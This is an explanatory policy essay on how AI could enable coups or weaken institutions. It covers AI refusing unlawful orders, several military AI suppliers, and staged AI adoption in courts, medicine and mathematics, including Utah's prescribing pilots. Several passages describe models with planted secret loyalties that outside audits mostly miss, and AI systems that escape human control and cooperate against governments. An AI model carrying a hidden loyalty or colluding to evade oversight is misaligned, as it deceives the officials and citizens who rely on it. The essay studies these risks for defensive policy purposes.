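The third is exclusive access to the strongest models. A small group could use them to plan, break into computers and influence public opinion faster than anyone else could respond, even if the army and civil service were still staffed entirely by people.

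An example with invented numbers illustrates how much human refusal can protect against a coup. Suppose a coup needs 20 people in key posts, any one of them could stop it by refusing, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of doing so. The chance that nobody refuses is 12 percent. If AI that always obeys takes over 15 of the posts, that chance rises to 59 percent.

If copies of a single model fill all 20 posts, they will probably all make the same decision, so the design of that model could matter more than the character of everyone it replaces. A model with a 10 percent chance of refusing would let the coup through 90 percent of the time, while one with a 99 percent chance would let it through only 1 percent of the time, much less often than the 20 people would.

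### Training models to refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require AI agents, at least in sensitive government work, to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal methods when carrying out legal ones. They think this matters most in government because punishing officials afterwards is already difficult. Officials often have legal immunity, the state may pay damages for them, and a president can pardon them.

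In one example, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine, and the prisoner loses his eyesight as a result. In the United States, the prisoner could sue a human warden. If an AI warden did the same in a state with strong immunity from lawsuits, he might have nobody to sue, because the AI is not legally a person and the medical staff had believed the forged note. The only dependable protection would be an AI that refused to forge it.

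This safeguard can fail when an unlawful plan consists of orders that look lawful. A South Korean appeals court sentenced Yoon to 23 years in prison on December 4, 2026, over a secret drone operation against North Korea's capital in October 2024. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) says he ordered the operation to justify martial law. An AI told to fly one of those drones might have seen only a military mission. Colonel Kim's response suggests a partial remedy. Models could be trained to withhold help with domestic military operations until they get a clear explanation, although a superior could still lie to them.

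Whoever controls a model's training can train it not to refuse. A reader named Linch, commenting on Cotra's essay, thinks governments are more likely to partly or fully nationalize AI companies than a company is to overpower the state. After nationalization, the executive branch could decide what frontier models are trained to value. A government can also decline to buy a model whose limits it dislikes, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

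Strict obedience to the law has drawbacks too. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) note that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. A civil service that applied every forgotten rule would be harsh and slow. It makes more sense to require near-perfect obedience to the constitution and the core of the criminal law, and to leave more discretion elsewhere.

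### When nobody knows whether an order is lawful

Suppose a president declares an emergency, says terrorists are about to attack the legislature, and orders an AI-run force to seal off the building. The constitution allows emergency powers, the opposition calls the order a coup, and no court has ruled on it.

South Korea faced a similar uncertainty. Its constitution lets the president declare martial law, and Yoon argued that he had done so to end a paralysis of government. According to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*, the trial court decided that using this power to stop the Assembly from functioning was insurrection. But the people who received orders on the night of the declaration had to decide whether to obey them long before the court ruled.

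| Event | Time after Yoon declared martial law |
|---|---|
| Colonel Kim first refuses the helicopters | 19 minutes |
| The helicopters reach the Assembly | 1 hour 13 minutes |
| The Assembly votes to end martial law | 2 hours 35 minutes |
| The Constitutional Court removes Yoon | 122 days |
| A trial court convicts him of insurrection | 443 days |

South Korea's Constitutional Court took 111 days from the filing of the case to reach its judgment, compared with 63 and 91 days in the country's two earlier presidential impeachments, according to the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*.

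An AI could judge for itself what the law requires, but O'Keefe and colleagues warn that it might reach a radically unorthodox conclusion and act on it. It could instead predict what a court would decide without illegitimate influences such as bribed judges, hidden evidence or a presidential pardon. But many rules that bind the executive never come before a court, so the AI may have little to base a prediction on.

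An AI deciding whether an order is lawful could also defer to the president's lawyers. In the United States, the president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. If an AI always accepted them, the president could get it to treat any order as lawful, but if it never did, a company's training could override an elected government on an ordinary legal question. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require the executive to use AI that sometimes rejects the president's interpretation.

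A judge could settle the matter, but a single judge whose ruling changed the behaviour of every government AI at once would have enormous power. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country. The panel would have to be on call day and night to be useful in an emergency.

If a panel of judges could rule quickly, an AI would do much less harm by waiting for its decision. Suppose obeying an unlawful order to seal off the legislature does 100 units of harm, and refusing a lawful one does 20, because a real attack might succeed. If q is the probability that the order is unlawful and the AI can only obey or refuse, it should refuse when 100q is greater than 20(1 − q), or when q is above about 17 percent. If judges could rule within an hour, and waiting that long did only 2 units of harm, the AI should wait rather than obey whenever q was above 2 percent.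 The legislature, not the company that trains the model, should set these numbers in advance, because they involve political judgments about how much risk to accept.

Legislators could require an AI to refuse any order that would stop the legislature from meeting or the courts from sitting. The AI may then not need to decide whether the emergency is genuine, because those bodies can settle the dispute. The Korean court reasoned similarly when it held that a president must resolve a conflict with the legislature through constitutional procedures, not force. The force in the example could guard the building against terrorists, but it would have to let the legislators in.

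For this rule to work, the AI would need some way to recognize a legitimate evacuation, perhaps by asking the legislature's own officers. The rule would not help if the legislature supported the coup. It also wouldn't cover quieter abuses, such as using tax investigations to punish opponents, though courts would have more time to act against those.

### Several suppliers for military AI

Suppose each supplier of military AI has a 1 in 20 chance of providing a compromised system, for example one with a secret loyalty. If the armed forces use three suppliers and the risks are independent, the chance that all three systems are compromised is 1 in 8,000.

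However, there is a 14 percent chance that at least one of the three suppliers is compromised. Whether three suppliers are safer than one therefore depends on how the armed forces combine their systems.

| Arrangement | Chance that compromised systems can act on their own | Chance that they can block a lawful order |
|---|---|---|
| Each supplier runs a separate part of the forces | 14% in at least one part | 14% in at least one part |
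| Any two of the three must approve an order | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three must approve an order | 0.0125% | 14% |

Requiring two approvals is a good compromise for decisions such as sending troops into a city. In the earlier example of three suppliers that each had an 80 percent chance of refusing an abusive request, needing two approvals instead of one would cut the government's chance of success from 49 percent to 10 percent. In combat, where seconds matter, armies would probably insist on a simpler system.

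The suppliers may not be independent. They train their models on much of the same data, buy many of the same chips and hire each other's engineers, so one flaw or one spy could compromise all of them. If there is a 1 percent chance of a shared failure, and each supplier's total risk is still 5 percent, the chance that all three are compromised is about 1 percent, roughly 80 times what it would be if they were independent. To reduce this risk, governments could check where each supplier gets its training data and bar anyone from working on more than one system.

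Cotra fears that if the American and Chinese armed forces both relied on AI that had escaped human control, the two countries' AI systems might cooperate against both governments, even if the systems had different goals.

Buying AI from several suppliers does little to protect against AI that is openly loyal to the president. If the government requires every supplier to build obedient systems, all of those systems will approve the president's orders.

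### Published rules, audits and equal access

Governments could publish the rules for what their AI will obey. The rules should cover whether a model serves the office or the person holding it, which orders it must always refuse, and what it does if the president and the legislature disagree. Officers and judges would then know what to expect, and legislators could object before a crisis.

A model may not follow its published rules, though, and a secret military version might have different rules. In *Loyalty Capture*, two sentences of instructions changed the models' advice, so a government would also need to disclose the standing instructions it gives its AI. It could show classified instructions to a legislative committee, and record every change and who approved it.

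Independent auditors could check whether a model has hidden loyalties, but they need access to the lab's data and training records. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that testing a model from outside mostly missed the loyalties they had planted, while checking the training data did better. Auditors must also confirm that the model in use is the one they examined, since someone could alter it after the audit.

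The better an audit is at finding secret loyalties, the more reassuring a clean result is. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of having one. If an audit that catches four out of five secret loyalties finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1 percent. If the audit catches only one in ten, the chance is still about 4.5 percent. An executive that wanted a clean result could choose a weak auditor, so the legislature should appoint the auditors and see their full reports.

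Legislatures and courts could also have their own models, as strong as the executive's. They could use them to search records of what government AI had done, to question official explanations and to draft orders quickly in a crisis. The executive would no longer have exclusive access to models this strong, but it could still withhold the records, cut the budget for computing power or ignore what the models found. Legislators could reduce the first two dangers by guaranteeing access to the records by law and running the models on their own chips. They should also buy at least one model from a company that doesn't supply the executive, because a shared supplier could plant the same secret loyalty in both sides' models.

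### AI as a fourth holder of power

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes that governments treat certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. Existing laws treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure. The paper doesn't claim that AI is conscious or should have legal personhood. States and companies aren't human either, but laws treat them as actors because of the power they exercise.

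The framework tracks five kinds of power among the four actors: economic power, power over knowledge, power over public narratives, official authority and physical force. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would spread authority among many centres, as a federal system does, and have the four actors check one another. They intend this approach for liberal democracies with market economies.

The framework helps identify power that an organization chart would miss. A ministry may keep a human in charge of every decision, but if one AI system selects all the information that person sees, the system has much of the power over the result. Courts may also struggle to review such decisions, because under administrative law they expect an official who can give reasons.

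But counting AI as a separate actor could make power look more evenly divided than it is. A president who controls the army's AI controls two of the four actors. AI can check the state only if the state can't change the AI's instructions, and an AI that resists human instructions is dangerous for other reasons. Law-following AI offers a limited form of independence, since it could refuse an unlawful order without pursuing goals of its own. Courts and legislators would still need a way to correct it.

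### Are these risks remote?

Many people may find AI-enabled coups far-fetched because rich democracies rarely have coups, armies adopt technology slowly, and an AI without robots can't occupy a building. A president who wanted to replace disloyal soldiers with machines would need years of public spending, which legislators could notice and stop. A slower loss of public influence might be the more realistic danger over that time.

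South Korea is a rich democracy, however, and several of the refusals that mattered there came from people in desk jobs. AI could approve flights, give legal advice and locate politicians well before robots could replace soldiers. Some governments are already interested in automating office work. O'Keefe and colleagues quote an American official who said of the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme in February 2025, "The end goal is replacing the human workforce with machines."

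A better objection is that people never refused orders very reliably. Won notes that officials have often carried out the orders behind history's worst atrocities. A well-designed AI might refuse more consistently than they did, so banning AI from government could mean giving up a stronger check on power as well as better public services. O'Keefe and colleagues are also sceptical of a ban, partly because governments may need AI to supervise the AI that companies use.

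Governments could instead keep people in the few posts that a coup would have to get past, such as control of the capital's airspace, access to ammunition and legal review of domestic deployments. In the earlier example, human officials in 5 of the 20 posts would stop the coup 41 percent of the time, even if every AI obeyed. The officials would need the authority to halt an operation and enough time to ask what it was for.

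## Courts, medicine and science taking on AI in stages

Judges and scientists can check power, as can officials who are able to refuse an order. A judge can rule against a government, and a scientist can show that a company's claims about its product are false. These checks depend on working courts and scientific fields, which AI could damage even if nobody wants to seize power. The risk depends largely on how fast each institution adopts AI and whether it can reverse course.

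### How an institution can collapse

An institution can collapse while it is still open if its staff get more work than they can handle, lose the skill to judge that work, or lose the public's trust. It can also collapse if the real decisions move elsewhere, even though it keeps its hearings, signatures and titles.

Overload begins when AI makes it easy to produce something that people still have to check. Suppose a court can decide 100 motions (requests for a ruling) a month and receives 95. If AI drafting raises that to 120, the backlog grows by 20 a month, and after a year a new motion waits more than two months before a judge reads it. Some filings will also be worse. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented, usually citations of cases that don't exist, and had recorded more than 500 by the end of 2025. Scientific reviewers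 have more to read too. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received 21,575 papers in 2025, 38 percent more than the year before. AI research was growing anyway, so writing tools explain only part of the rise.

The clearest measurement of lost skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in a Lancet journal, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not a randomized trial, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed. But if AI was the cause, the doctors' unaided detection rate fell by about a fifth within months. Clinics rely on these same doctors to catch the AI's mistakes.

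No equally clear measurement shows that AI has reduced public trust in an institution. Gallup found that Americans' confidence in their courts fell from 59 percent in 2020 to 35 percent in 2024, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. Courts therefore have little trust left to lose if AI adds to their mistakes.

It is hard to notice when people have stopped doing an institution's real work, because its output still looks normal. In November 2025, Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, estimated that AI had written 21 percent of the reviews for ICLR, another large AI conference. Authors still received reviews and a decision, but some were no longer getting another scientist's judgment. The same year, two American federal judges withdrew rulings with serious errors and later explained that their staff had used AI to draft the rulings.

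### Two accounts of decline

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five other researchers, explains how institutions might keep running but stop serving people. States and companies have treated people tolerably well partly because they needed them. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. If AI did the work and the state taxed AI companies instead of wages, that reason would weaken, much as oil revenue frees some governments from having to please taxpayers. This could happen without an AI rebelling or anyone planning it. Each organization would replace people because its competitors were doing so, and people would gradually lose the influence they needed to reverse the process.

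Institutions also serve people for reasons other than their labour, however. Pensioners do no paid work, but governments look after them because they vote. But workers won many political rights through strikes and similar pressure, so votes may give people less power if nobody can strike. The argument is about incentives, so it gives little idea of how quickly any of this would happen.

The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey expect damage sooner, from ordinary use of existing AI. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" and argue that AI erodes expertise, short-circuits decisions and isolates people from each other. Courts, universities and newspapers adapt because the people in them argue, take responsibility and learn from colleagues. A junior lawyer who asks a chatbot instead of a senior partner gets an answer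 faster, but the partner never hears what juniors find confusing, and both may miss that a rule has stopped making sense.

The Polish study supports their point about expertise. But calling AI a death sentence for institutions implies that how they use it makes little difference, which is doubtful. A clinic could have its doctors work without AI one day a week, and a court could use AI to find precedents but not to draft rulings.

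Hartzog and Silbey's argument suggests that courts should keep AI out. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, doing so may not protect the courts, because companies tired of waiting could take their disputes to private arbitrators who use AI.

### Do people set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think its effects on society will depend more on "the speed of human and organizational change". They disagree both with those who expect superintelligence to sweep institutions aside and with those who want to preserve institutions as they are. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

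Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. AI may discover drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. People who doubt AI's impact often end their argument there, while Kapoor and colleagues want to find out which parts of the delay are necessary and whether computer simulation could replace some tests. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei similarly warns that a surge of drug candidates designed with AI would overwhelm the American and European regulatory systems, which a candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept a simulation, so that they can adopt one as soon as it works.

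If people set the pace of adoption, institutions have time to test AI before they rely on it, and to notice the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But an institution can set the pace only if it can keep AI out until it is ready. A regulator can keep an untested drug off the market, but a court has no practical way to stop litigants from drafting with AI. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. Fields where a computer can check the answer may therefore have the least time to prepare.

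### Utah's prescribing pilot

Medicine controls entry well because prescribing requires a licence. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which AI prescribes acne treatments to adults. The company says no other American state regulator has let AI issue initial prescriptions, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Patients pay $4.99 a month, fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. They get a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes and, if appropriate, a prescription.

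The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the limits. The AI can prescribe only low-risk treatments for the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It must turn away, or pass to a doctor, anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Oversight loosens in three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review | Minimum length |
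|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before it goes out | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | No fixed number | A doctor reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every side effect and every case the AI passed on | None |

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a stricter review schedule, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third.

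### What the stages can detect

Suppose the AI makes a particular mistake in 1 case out of 200, and doctors always recognize it. Each case has a 99.5 percent chance of not containing the mistake, so the chance that doctors see no example in 100 cases is 0.995^100, or 61 percent. For 500 cases, it is 8 percent. The next table gives the same calculation for other mistakes.

| How often the mistake occurs | Chance of missing it in 100 cases | Chance of missing it in 500 cases |
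|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 200 | 61% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the second stage covers about 500 more patients. That would bring the total to 600 and cut the chance of missing a 1-in-200 mistake to 5 percent.

The early stages can thus find common mistakes but not rare ones. Doctors would have to review about 30,000 cases to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a mistake that occurs once in 10,000. The short list of drugs probably protects patients more than the reviews do, since the wrong acne cream usually causes no more than irritated skin, and the patient can stop using it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy applies the same principle to all its pilots and is less willing to test AI where a wrong answer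 would do more harm or be harder to undo.

The 95 percent rule is also imprecise. Over 100 cases, an AI that truly agreed with doctors 90 percent of the time would have a 6 percent chance of passing, and one that agreed 93 percent of the time would have a 29 percent chance. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its AI's earlier recommendations, but an AI with a true rate of exactly 96 percent would still fail 21 percent of the time. An agreement rate also counts all mistakes equally, although a slightly weak cream matters much less than a missed pregnancy.

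Doctors also miss mistakes. If they recognized only four out of five examples of the 1-in-200 mistake, the chance of never catching it in 500 cases would rise from 8 to 13 percent. Other mistakes would escape every reviewer, because the doctors see much the same photographs and answers as the AI. A patient who doesn't know she is pregnant will look eligible to both the doctor and the AI. And acne treatments often take two or three months to work, so the first stage could end before anyone knows whether they helped.

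In the third stage, the timing of reviews matters as much as their number. Suppose Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, and a software update introduces a mistake in 1 case out of 50. A monthly sample of 100 has an 87 percent chance of catching the mistake, but by then about 20 patients will have received the wrong treatment. Reviewing 25 cases a week takes the same amount of work, with a 40 percent chance of catching the mistake in the first week and a 64 percent chance by the end of the second. Reviewing a fixed percentage of cases also works poorly for a small service. With only 200 prescriptions a month, doctors would review 20 and miss a 1-in-200 mistake in nine months out of ten. Utah could fix this by requiring a minimum number of reviews.

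### How Utah changed an earlier pilot

Utah had already learned from a pilot in which AI from another company, Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had found out about the agreement late and urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, reviewers agreed with 91 percent of the AI's recommendations to renew in the first five months, though the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors.

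The state has since tightened the rules. Originally, the AI could start sending refills straight to pharmacists after doctors had checked 250 in total. But the pilot covered 192 drugs, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, so doctors would have checked an average of 1.3 refills per drug. Now they must check 250 within each group of medications before the AI can send that group's refills straight to pharmacists. The state also removed two drugs from the list, one of them a treatment for irregular heartbeat. A working group of the medical board now comments on new proposals before the state approves them.

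Because doctors were still checking every refill, the state could correct these faults before patients depended on the AI alone. If Doctronic had started with full autonomy, the board's letter would probably have arrived after thousands of unchecked refills.

### Mathematics without stages

Mathematics had no such waiting period because proving a theorem doesn't require a licence. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results at once.

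Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before the October release. The survey measured expectations, so it can't show how many will leave, but it shows how quickly confidence in a career can fall.

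Mathematics faces a different problem from the flood of court filings, because software called a proof checker can confirm that each step of a formal proof follows from the last. Mathematicians don't have to find every error themselves, but they still have to understand the results and decide which ones matter. Universities also need a new way to judge young mathematicians, who used to show their ability mainly by proving new theorems. A doctorate takes about five years and hiring committees typically meet once a year, while AI can settle a student's thesis problem in an afternoon. If many students leave the field, journals could go on publishing correct theorems that hardly anyone understands.

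Kapoor and colleagues are right that people adapt more slowly than AI improves. In medicine, this delays the use of AI and gives doctors time to test it, but in mathematics it delayed only the profession's response.

Laboratory science lies in between, because experiments still take time. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT report that 637 American and British scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 percent said it had shrunk. An untested idea does little harm while it waits, but the risk is that laboratories will clear the backlog by testing less carefully or by letting AI decide what is worth testing.

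### Rules for letting AI in

A trial should be easy to reverse in practice as well as in law. Utah can end an agreement at any time, and the initial term lasts at most 12 months. After a critical failure, a company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to full human review. But if Nolla were issuing 1,000 prescriptions a month, the third stage would require about 100 reviews, while returning to two approvals per prescription would require 2,000. Unless Nolla had enough reviewers available for that twentyfold increase, it would have to turn patients away, which is tolerable when they need acne treatment but would not be if they needed insulin.

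People also need to keep practising the work they supervise. Doctors could decide some cases before seeing the AI's recommendation. This would preserve their skill and measure more accurately how often they agree with the AI, since people tend to accept a suggestion they have already seen. Courts could have clerks research some cases without AI and compare the results.

Someone has to answer for each decision. In Utah, every prescription goes out under a named doctor's licence, and companies must have insurance or funds to cover mistakes by their AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to avoid liability for physical or medical harm. But a doctor who reviews a tenth of the prescriptions is also responsible for the rest. That is fair only if the doctor can halt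 the system and has time to investigate. A judge's main duty is to give reasons, so judges should not sign rulings they can't explain.

Using several suppliers makes it easier to drop one. Utah has authorized three companies to renew prescriptions, though one had not started by early October. The case for several suppliers is stronger in courts. If trial and appeal judges relied on the same AI, appeals would tend to repeat mistakes made at trial, and the company that trained the AI could influence both decisions.

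Finally, institutions should take on only as much AI-generated work as they can review. Utah does this by limiting the number of patients in its early stages. A conference could cap the number of papers per author or require authors to review in return, and a court could fine lawyers for invented citations. But courts should be careful with fees and caps, because AI also helps people bring genuine claims when they can't afford a lawyer.

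Caution can also harm patients. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recall that after Congress tightened American drug rules in 1962, critics complained of a "drug lag" that kept useful medicines from people who needed them. Patients who can't get a dermatologist's appointment may be worse off waiting than taking a small risk with AI.

Staged trials may also fall behind the technology. If the length of tasks that AI can do keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold during a one-year pilot, and the company will want to replace the model that doctors approved. The new model may be better on average but make different mistakes. Regulators could require each major update to repeat a shortened first stage, with doctors approving every prescription again. If updates came every few weeks, that stage would never end, which is one practical reason to slow AI development while institutions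 adapt.
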